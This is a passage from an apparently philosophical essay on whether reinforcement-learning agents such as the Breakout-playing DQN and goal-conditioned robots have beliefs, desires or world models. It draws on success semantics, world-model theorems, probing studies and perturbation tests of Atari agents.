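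Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their argument supports a weaker conclusion. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame can still be right or wrong about the speed. Some frames may also be better than others. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's idea of choosing the most useful description for prediction or explanation, but they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. Bennett's unity condition could be one, since it favours describing a system by a goal only where the goal explains something that a simple mechanism doesn't. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

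### The conditions compared

The thermostat in the table is the simple kind with a metal strip. The answers for the bee are the most open to dispute. A forager's memory of where flowers are guides both its own flight and its dance for other bees, but it isn't obvious that these serve separate desires. Bees can find their way by the sun and by landmarks, and they can recognise a learned colour under different lighting. The answers for the rat depend on what it is doing, since a well-practised lever press can continue after the rat has stopped wanting the pellets.

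| Condition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Bee | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal state causes an output that succeeds under some condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same state serves several independent desires | No | No | Perhaps, in flying and dancing | Yes, though not in habits |
| No single link from stimulus to response explains the behaviour | No | Probably not | Probably, in finding its way to food | Yes, in searching for food |
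| The state guides behaviour because of learning | No | No | Yes, for flower colours and places | Yes, for levers and mazes |
| Perception stays constant as stimulation changes | No | No | Yes, for colour | Yes, for objects seen at different sizes and angles |
| Treating it as a believer helps to predict what it does | Barely | A little | Often | Very often |

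## Applying the criterion to a game-playing policy and a robot controller

In the Atari game Breakout, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. *IxDRL* (2023), which presents a toolkit for analysing trained players, lists four actions: do nothing, fire, right and left. The player earns a reward for each broken brick and loses one of five lives each time a ball gets past the paddle. A network that has learned to play Breakout is a good test case for success semantics because its actions can fail and, unlike an ordinary thermostat, it learned them.

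### How a deep Q-network learns

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, and trained it on Breakout and six other games. Its input is the four most recent frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, which is enough to show the ball's direction. For each available action, the network outputs a number, Q(s, a), that estimates the value of taking action a in situation s and playing well afterwards. DQN usually takes the action with the highest number. During training, all its moves were random at first, and this fell to one in ten, so that it would also try actions with lower estimates.

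After an action, the learning rule compares the old estimate with a better-informed one. Butlin gives the difference as:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the difference is positive, the action turned out better than expected and its estimate goes up.

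Suppose that γ is 0.9, that every estimate starts at 0, and that each update moves an estimate half of the way. In situation s₁, the ball is falling and the paddle is one step too far to the right. Moving left earns nothing but leads to s₂, where the paddle is under the ball. Staying put in s₂ returns the ball, which breaks a brick and earns 1. (To keep the sums short, the ball reaches the wall in one step and nothing afterwards has any value.)

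The first time through, the move left changes no estimate, because the reward and the estimates for s₂ are all 0. Staying put does change one:

Staying put in s₂: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so its value rises from 0 to 0.5

The next time the player moves left in s₁, it again earns nothing, but it arrives in a situation that now has some value:

Moving left in s₁: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its value rises from 0 to 0.225

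After many repetitions, the two values settle at 1 and 0.9. The move left gets its value from a brick that breaks one step later. Credit can pass back through longer sequences in the same way, so a player can come to prefer an action that earns nothing now over one that earns a little immediately.

A real DQN estimates values with a neural network instead of a table. It adjusts its weights to bring each estimate closer to the target, which also changes its estimates for similar screens. The targets depend on the network's own weights, so they shift as it learns. Its moves also affect what it learns from, since a player that favours the left will mostly see situations on the left. To stabilise training, Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million steps of play and trained the network on random samples from them. DQN averaged 168 points on Breakout, against 31 for an expert human and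 1.2 for random play. It remained far behind the human on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues thought required longer-term strategies.

### What the Breakout network might believe

Suppose the ball is going to come down to the left of the paddle, and the network moves the paddle left. The candidate for a belief is a pattern of activations that occurs when the ball is heading there and that gives "left" the highest value. The move succeeds if the ball comes down on the left, so by Ramsey's formula the network believes that the ball will come down on the left. If a programmer inserts a fake ball and the paddle moves to meet it, the belief is false.

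Finding something in the network that functions as a desire is harder. No input specifies a goal, and the network plays the same way after training, when it no longer receives a reward. The closest thing to a desire is the rule of taking the highest-valued action, together with the training that shaped the values. An observer might therefore infer the desire from the training reward, which differed slightly from the game's score. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 so that the same settings would work for every game. As a result, the network couldn't learn to prefer large rewards to small ones. Its training favoured scoring often, whereas a spectator would naturally say that it wanted a high score.

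Spectators have also credited Breakout players with more elaborate aims. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes how DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, which let the ball bounce around behind the wall and knock out bricks from there. A spectator might be tempted to say that the network wanted to send the ball through the tunnel and believed that the tunnel was in a certain place.

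Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a similar idea on a Breakout player trained by a different method. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The map highlighted the area around a tunnel, as one would expect if the player had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they mirrored the wall of bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the highlighting did not move with it. The player therefore doesn't seem to have learned to aim at tunnels in general, although the maps show what affected its choices and not where it would have sent the ball.

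Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on such maps, and found more direct experimental evidence for only three. One claim was that a player had noticed a diver and misunderstood it as an enemy, which amounts to crediting the player with a false belief. Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how to falsify this claim. Success semantics helps a little, because if shooting is useful only when the target is an enemy, then a player that shoots at a diver has made a mistake. But the observer still has to know what the player is trying to achieve.

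### One aim for every action

The farm dog's belief about the pond could lead it to drink, swim or chase ducks, and an observer could compare the conditions under which each action succeeded. An observer cannot make this comparison with the Breakout network. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and training procedure for every game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Butlin adds that training it on a second game destroys its ability to play the first.

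A move to the left makes sense if the network believes the ball will land on the left and wants to return it, and equally if it believes the ball will land on the right and wants to avoid it. Its training gives a reason to reject the second explanation, since the network was rewarded for returning the ball and not for missing it. But the training doesn't help decide whether the network's state represents that the ball will land on the left or that left is the best move. As long as the network's only aim is to return the ball, the move succeeds under the same conditions on either reading.

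If an engineer reversed the aim by making the program choose the action with the lowest value, the paddle would presumably dodge the ball. This still wouldn't show what the state represents, because a player trying to lose has as much reason to avoid the best move as to avoid the ball.

The problem also arises for software that infers beliefs and desires from behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that observes the paths of simulated agents and infers what each wants to do and which places it believes are available. Because the early part of a path fits several explanations, the model also uses the same agent's past behaviour. It learns from a simulator that supplies the correct beliefs and desires. Nobody has a list of the correct beliefs and desires for the Breakout network, and all its past games served the same aim. The method also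 assumes that the behaviour can be represented as coming from beliefs and desires, which is the point in dispute for the Breakout network.

The network may not have separate beliefs and desires. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some states describe the world and direct behaviour at once. Her example is a hen's food call. It directs the chicks to come and eat, and it also describes food as being there, since the call does its job only if there is some. She assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to action, without their first forming a belief that there is food and combining it with a desire to eat to work out what to do. Millikan considers such states more primitive than beliefs and desires, because a pure description is of no use to an animal that can't combine it with a goal.

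The Breakout network's state seems to be of this kind. It describes the ball as coming down on the left and directs the paddle there. The description can be false, so the network can make a mistake without having a belief. Millikan's account of what such a state describes is also close to success semantics. On her account, the state describes the condition that must hold for it to guide action successfully in the way that explains why states of its type have persisted.

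The network may be more flexible than the chicks in one respect. A state that represents where the ball will land could lead the paddle left or right, depending on what another state represents about the paddle's position. The first state could then combine with other information, which is part of what Starzak and Newen require of a belief, but not with different desires. Millikan's treatment of bees suggests that this isn't enough for belief. A bee may mark the location of nectar on an inner map, but if it only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, she counts the mark as both describing where the nectar is and directing the bee to collect it.

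### A robot arm with different targets

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input, so an observer can vary the goal and see what changes. For example, a robot arm with a camera might be able to follow several instructions about a cup. The arm is in an internal state, C, and the observer wants to know what C is about.

| Instruction | What the arm does | When the action succeeds |
|---|---|---|
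| Pick up the cup | Reaches into the back left corner and closes its gripper | The cup is in that corner and narrow enough to grip |
| Knock over the cup | Swings at the back left corner | The cup is in that corner and light enough to topple |
| Wipe the table without touching the cup | Wipes everywhere except the back left corner | The cup is in that corner and the rest of the table is clear |

All three actions depend on the cup being in the back left corner, so that is C's truth condition. If the arm could only pick up cups, C might just as well represent that the back left corner is the place to send the gripper. The instruction to wipe the table counts against this, because under that instruction C keeps the arm away from the corner. Like the dog's wish to stay dry, the instruction also helps to keep some obstacles out of C's content, since a glass screen in front of the cup wouldn't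 stop the arm from wiping the rest of the table.

The instruction serves as the desire, since it combines with C to produce an action and determines whether that action succeeds. For working out what C is about, it matters only that the goal can change while C stays the same, even if the desire might be said to belong to the person who chose the instruction.

The observer can't tell from these three tasks whether C stays the same. Training might have produced three separate policies inside one network, each with its own state for the cup's position, and the instruction might only switch between them. The arm would then be like the three thermostats in one box. If the arm could put a saucer beside the cup without any training on that instruction, that would be some evidence against separate policies, because the arm would probably be using information about the cup that isn't tied to one task.

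Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, would resist the conclusion that C is about the cup. They argue that representations in reinforcement learning stand for expected rewards and for predicted states of a formal environment, which is part of the algorithm's specification. On their view, it matters whether these representations help to maximise reward, not whether they are accurate. But they accept that a robot hand can pick up a real leaf only if its controller takes account of things like the leaf's location and size. Success semantics explains why reward depends on accuracy here. If the arm can carry out its various instructions only when the cup is in the corner, its success depends on C being accurate about the cup.

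### Butlin's minimal agents

So far we have assumed that DQN's moves are actions. Butlin argues that they are, because DQN is a minimal agent, unlike AlexNet, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet has learned to output "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, which is enough to meet Dretske's conditions for action. But its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training corrects each answer separately. DQN's moves change the screens it will see, and its learning rule uses the next screen as well as the reward. For Butlin, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to the consequences of its outputs and serves to increase reward over a whole episode.

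This excludes some systems that people might expect to count as agents. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze isn't one either, because it didn't learn any of its turns, even though each one helps it reach the exit.

Engineers often stop training a policy once it plays well enough, then use it unchanged. Butlin counts such a frozen policy as an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On his view, a network that begins with random moves gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does.

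Butlin reaches a different verdict on copies of DQN. Suppose engineers record the moves DQN makes on a great many screens and train another network to give the same outputs. The copy might play Breakout just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it was trained only to match the recorded moves and its training was not sensitive to where those moves led.

This is hard to accept if the two networks work in the same way inside. Butlin considers judging a system instead by how it reasons when it acts. He objects that this would make it hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning about a given output. Someone who prefers this alternative could reply that neither is an agent.

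Copies also make it harder to identify a network's desire from its training history. Suppose the original DQN mistakes a speck for the ball and moves left, and the copy, which was trained to match it, does the same. Only the copy has done what its training favoured. Its state is true if its aim is to match the original, but false if its aim is to return the ball. The problem is less serious for the robot arm, because a copy of the arm would receive the same instructions.

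Minimal agency doesn't require much. Butlin says his notion of a goal differs from the one psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. A frozen DQN would fail a devaluation test. If breaking bricks began to lower its score, it would keep breaking them because its values wouldn't change.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further for systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead, and holds that they can reasonably be said to act for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he discusses in his earlier paper, shows how such a system might work. It learns one table of the situations that actions lead to and another of the rewards in those situations. It then calculates a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action of the most rewarding sequence. If bricks began to reduce the score, R-Max could revise its table of rewards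 and choose differently without relearning what its moves do.

Unlike DQN's single number for "left", R-Max's tables specify what moving left would lead to, so they come much closer to the instrumental beliefs that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires an agent to be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions. By that standard, a player that learned only values wouldn't be an agent.

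### Can a policy without a model intend anything?

Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a policy can have intentions without a model. They compare such a policy to the fast, intuitive thinking that some psychologists call System 1. People act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time, so planning may not be necessary for intention.

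Ashton and Franklin apply a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward for the outcome might count as wanting it. If training makes an action more likely because the action tends to bring about the outcome, and the policy then chooses that action, the policy arguably meets the other two conditions. Ashton and Franklin wonder whether this is "stretching belief too far". It seems to be, because Duff's definition requires a belief about the outcome. Training explains why moving left has a high value, but the value doesn't specify what moving left will achieve.

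The comparison with human habits has a similar weakness. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who accepts that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the agent formed a relevant conscious intention at some point, even long ago. Nothing in DQN's training suggests that it ever formed such an intention.

Duff also offers a test of failure, by which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in its own eyes. Ashton and Franklin suggest a similar test for policies that estimate values, with disappointment as the sign of a failed aim. When DQN misses the ball during training, its new estimate may well be lower than the old one, which is at least a little like disappointment. A frozen policy no longer compares the two. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call a model-free policy intentional only when we consider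 it together with the environment that trained it.

Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, warns against settling such questions by choice of words. He compares calling every trained policy an agent to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before the investigation is over. Researchers already used the term in 1995, before deep learning, so it doesn't reflect any discovery about how today's networks work. Turner would reserve it for policies known to do something like planning towards a goal they represent internally. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning encourages such planning, but considers most of the evidence weak.

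A review published with Turner's essay accepts his point but says he takes it too far. If an agent is something that learns about its environment, plans and carries out its plans, then the whole training process is a better candidate than the finished policy, which is more like the plan. Butlin and Turner disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since Butlin's criterion is about how a policy came about and Turner's is about what happens inside it. Someone who wants to know whether the policy has beliefs needs to look at both. DQN is model-free because its learning algorithm doesn't explicitly build a model of the game, but a network trained this way could still contain one.

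## Proofs that success at many goals requires a model of the environment

The algorithm that trains DQN doesn't build a model of the game, but a network can contain a model that nobody designed it to have. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must contain a model of their environment. If an agent does well enough at enough different goals, an observer who knows only the agent's goals and choices can work out roughly how the environment behaves. This holds whatever the agent's training or internal design.

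Richens and colleagues don't discuss success semantics, though their theorem closely resembles it. Both derive facts about the world from an agent's goals and choices. But the theorem assumes that the agent usually succeeds, whereas success semantics also applies to agents that fail, as the farm dog would if it ran to a pond that the farmer had filled in.

### The theorem and its error bound

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability, P, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a robot at a sticky door, one example is the chance that a push opens the door.

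The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions. Its goal-conditioned policy always gives the same action for the same goal and history.

A goal can require several steps in order, and it can allow alternative sequences of steps. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

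The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.5 must manage at least 40 per cent. The theorem states that the observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

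|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that a push opens the door half the time, so P is 0.5, and that the robot can handle goals up to depth 51. If δ is 0, the error bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10, so the estimate must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. If δ is 0.5, the robot may succeed only half as often as it could, but the bound rises only to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, so the estimate must still lie between about 0.36 and 0.64.

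The bound is less informative about rare events. If the door opens on 1 per cent of pushes, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, even when δ is 0. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without learning much about rare events.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

In the proof, the observer offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot first presses either a green or a red button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. It can take as long as it likes to return to the closed door after each push. The button it presses first shows which alternative it has chosen, and the observer repeats the offer for different values of k.

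| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Perfect robot's button | Robot with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red | Either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green | Either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green | Green |

A perfect robot first presses green when k is 3, so the observer divides 3 by 10 and estimates the probability as 0.3. The less reliable robot may press either button when k is 2 or 3, because even the worse alternative is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could first press green when k is 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Goals with more pushes give finer estimates. The proof only requires the robot to succeed at a small set of goals like these, not at every goal up to depth n.

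The either-or goals also avoid the problem that obstacles such as the dog's fence pose for success semantics, because the chance that a push opens the door already accounts for anything that might jam it. Both alternatives require the same ten pushes and differ only in how often the door has to open. The drawback is that the observer learns only what pushing achieves.

### Agents that need no such model

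Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent may need no model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. A robot that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its next action must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely any action is to work. An observer who saw only the robot's choices could never rule out that all its actions have the same effects. If they did, any choice would be perfect whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the choices put no limits on the probabilities.

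This result helps answer the liberality objection. According to Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, by this standard, even a policy that always performs the same action would count as a model. Their own theorem gives no reason to credit a simple thermostat with a model, since a thermostat responds only to the present temperature and can't pursue a long series of goals.

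DQN can learn to prefer moves whose reward comes much later, but the theorem doesn't cover it either, because it takes no goal as an input and so an observer can't offer it a choice between two goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers how much a policy with a single aim can reveal about its environment. An observer starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward in the actual one. If there are s states and m actions, she gains exactly s × log₂(m) bits of information about the environment.

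With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy reveals about 46 bits about the environment, just enough to specify the best action in each state. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, because they are real numbers. Breakout has four actions, so if the result carried over to it, a perfect player's moves would reveal two bits per state. DQN isn't a perfect player, but the comparison suggests why we can't tell from its moves alone whether it represents where the ball will land or only that left is the best move. Its activations may contain more information than its moves reveal.

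### A test on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The average error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.171, with 500 steps and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. More training reduced the error more than deeper goals did, since the average error for agents trained on only 500 steps was still 0.155 at depth 600.

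Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked fairly well, because an agent that did well on average usually made informative choices. This result is relevant to real agents, which are unlikely to be competent at every goal on a long list.

The experiment shows that an observer can recover much of an agent's model from its choices alone. Each agent was designed to build an explicit model from its experience and use it to plan, so the experiment doesn't show that agents develop a model without being designed to.

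### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons could always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The bound is also looser. For a door that opens half the time, with goals of depth 51 and a δ of 0, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

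Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. There are 176 different sequences of ten pushes in which the door opens at most three times, and the original goals accept all of them. Cifuentes's goals have just two alternatives, such as the door opening on every one of r pushes or staying shut on every one of s pushes. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row. Then:

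(1 − P)³ ≥ P ≥ (1 − P)⁴

This puts P between about 0.28 and 0.32. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original bound.

Cifuentes's third extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in, but it shows less about what they know of their surroundings than one might expect. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the real states and there is no time limit, so once the robot has pressed a button, it can do as well as possible by moving at random. It will eventually have pushed the door often enough, perhaps without knowing that it was at the door. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, the agent might succeed without knowing the transition probabilities.

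*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to beliefs about the present. Its agents bet on what they will observe after a series of actions, and they need to do well only on average. The ball hidden behind a block, for example, has a 0.8 chance of being on the left if the light flashes and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. An agent that remembers whether the light flashed can win 80 per cent of its bets on where the ball will come out. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases will win only 50 per cent however it bets, which is 37.5 per cent less than the best possible result.

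Any agent that does better than this must have a memory that depends on whether the light flashed. Nayebi calls such memory "belief-like", and it does carry information about something the agent can't currently see. But the conclusion depends on which bets the agent faces, because it needn't distinguish between situations if no bet depends on the difference. Such a memory could also be closer to a Bayesian belief state than to a plain belief that the ball is on the left.

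### Agents that are good at only some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that the original theorem requires a level of competence that imperfect agents can't maintain as goals get deeper. They show that if an agent responds only to the current state and the goal, and is less than perfect, then for any failure rate δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only goals up to a maximum depth n. But Richens and colleagues also point out that, for any fixed δ below 1, the estimates become as accurate as one likes if n is large enough, and an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep δ fixed as n grows.

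One proposal is to check an agent's grasp of one transition at a time. In an experiment with a maze of 625 cells, a key and a door were placed where the agent had passed this check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. Checking transitions separately also seems more realistic for animals, since a dog may know its own yard well and the next street hardly at all. However, whoever runs the check must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it.

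Harwood and colleagues object that the goals are unnatural. Few agents would need to push a door ten times and have it open no more than three times. A dog might do well at everything dogs normally want and still be very bad at goals like these, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

### From a recoverable model to a belief

A belief can be false, but the theorem guarantees that the recovered model is nearly true. If the robot were badly wrong about the door, it would press the wrong button too often to meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent need only do well by the standards of its own model, and the procedure then recovers that model whether or not it is accurate. But as they acknowledge, this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that the agent has one.

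Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as doing well. An observer might conclude that the agent falsely believes it is in that environment, but failure alone doesn't establish this, because the agent might instead have an accurate model of its actual environment and plan badly.

The recovered model also leaves out the current state of the environment, which many beliefs are about. It specifies what would happen if the robot pushed the door, much like the instrumental belief that Heyes and Dickinson tested for in rats. It doesn't specify whether the door is shut now, because in the original theorem the robot can always see that. The dog's state B1, by contrast, represented a pond that was out of sight behind the barn. Nayebi's result partly addresses this limitation, but only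 for facts that affect the agent's bets.

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown how an agent uses its model, or whether it uses the model to plan. The observer estimates the probability that the door will open from many separate choices, and no single state inside the robot has to represent that probability. She would get the same estimate from a huge table listing which button to press for each goal. The conference version of the paper has a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is safer than "need" because a policy can contain information that the agent never consults. Even "contain" may suggest too much, because people use "world model" so broadly that any policy can seem to have one implicitly, as Zhu (2026) remarks in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

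How much this matters depends on what a belief is. If having a belief means being disposed to act in a certain pattern, a robot that makes the right choice across hundreds of different goals has much of what it takes to believe that the door usually sticks. A representationalist will also want evidence of an internal state that helps produce those choices. Researchers would have such evidence if they could alter one state and the robot then behaved, whatever its goal, as if the door opened easily.

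## What Atari-playing networks encode about the game

The theorem about general agents doesn't cover players like DQN, but researchers can look inside such a network for states that carry information about the ball. The Atari 2600 console had only 128 bytes of working memory, where each game's program stored values such as the ball's position and the score. The software that runs these games today lets researchers read those bytes at every step, so they can check a probe's output against the true state of the game. They can also overwrite a byte, for example to stop an opponent from moving, and see how the network responds.

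### Scoring probes against the console's memory

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated copies of the games' code to work out what the bytes stand for. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games. Pong has six: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record whether a particular brick is still there.

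To test a network, Anand and colleagues froze it, fed it frames from a game and trained one linear probe for each variable on 35,000 frames. A linear probe can only weigh and add up activations. Each variable was stored as a byte, so its probe had to pick the right value out of 256. The researchers then tested the probes on 10,000 other frames, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

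They were mainly interested in networks that learn about a game without rewards. Their own network learned to match patches of one frame with the next frame. They compared it with six alternatives, including a rule that always guesses the most common value, an untrained network with random weights, and a network trained on the labels themselves, which shows roughly how well a probe could do. The table gives the average scores for these three and for their network, on frames from players that moved at random.

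| What the probe had to identify | Most common value | Untrained network | Anand and colleagues' network | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
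| Everything else, such as remaining bricks | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects were the hardest to decode from every network, probably because they take up few pixels. In Breakout and Pong, the small object is the ball, which matters more to a player than anything else on the screen.

### Good players with poor probe scores

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed networks that had learned to play using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. Probes on these networks averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for probes on the untrained network given the same frames and 0.11 for always guessing the most common value. Probes scored lower on the PPO network than on the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games. In Pong, the PPO network averaged 21 points, the highest score possible, but its probes scored 0.09.

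If these scores are a fair measure, a network can play Pong perfectly without any internal state from which a linear probe can decode the ball's position. That would make it harder to credit the network with a belief about the ball. Success semantics could still assign a content, because the success of the network's moves would still depend on where the ball is, but there might be no internal state that has that content.

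Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary and say it needs checking with other policies and models. One reason for caution is that the PPO player never scored above zero in four of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, so its network can't show what good players encode there. Without those games, the gap narrows to about 0.29 against 0.35.

The untrained network is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it hasn't learned what to ignore and so passes on a scrambled version of the whole picture, including the scoreboard. A player doesn't need to keep all of this information, and some games hardly require looking at the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65 per cent of the best possible reward, according to *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

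The probes may also have been trained to predict the wrong facts. Suppose the ball in Pong is at height 120 and the paddle at 110, and a moment later they are at 60 and 50. The right move is the same both times. A network that kept only the difference, 10, could play very well, but a probe trained to predict the ball's exact height would do little better than chance. Such a network would represent the ball as slightly above its paddle, which is all it needs to choose a move.

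### Later probes

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that predict a game's next frames. An agent can practise inside such a network instead of in the real game. The probes estimated positions as numbers, and closer estimates scored higher. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse.

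In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. They recovered its vertical position less accurately, with 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, both networks reached at least 0.97 for the ball. Probes on a randomly initialised model and on the raw pixels did worse than guessing the average ball position, so the trained networks had made the ball easier to find. Both networks also scored above 0.99 for the paddle's position in Breakout, but so did the raw pixels, so this score is not evidence that the networks learned anything about the paddle.

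Most of what IRIS encodes about the ball also comes from its first stage, which compresses each image. The R² for the ball was 0.83 after that stage, and the stage that predicts how the game continues raised it by only 0.02.

Zhang found that at one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball had an R² of −0.27, while a probe that was itself a small neural network reached 0.91. The layer contained information about the ball, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. The same might be true of the PPO networks, which could help explain the PPO players' poor scores. However, a powerful enough probe could learn to find the ball by itself, and its success would then show little about the network.

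IRIS and DIAMOND learned to predict the screen and, as expected, they keep track of what is on it. This doesn't show that a policy does the same. An agent can also play well without an especially good predictor. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that learned Pong partly by practising inside their own predictive networks. All five played about as well as their original developers had reported. But when the researchers ran the predictive networks separately, with another policy choosing the moves, they found errors in whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how the game responded to actions.

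Evidence from outside Atari suggests that training on rewards alone may not produce a neat internal map. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents in a survival game that learned both to collect rewards and to predict their own position. Their activations had a clear spatial structure, which disappeared when the researchers removed the position-prediction task from training.

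### Changing the game

Researchers can test how a network uses its information about the ball by changing the game and seeing whether the network still plays well. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a way to do this by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used an expanded version, with more than 224 variations on 33 games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Most variations make a game easier or only change how it looks, so a harder task can't explain a drop in score.

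They trained networks on the original games, or used networks others had trained, and tested them on the variations without further training. They also recruited people, who each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. The table shows typical scores before and after each change for two kinds of network and for the people. IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

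| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
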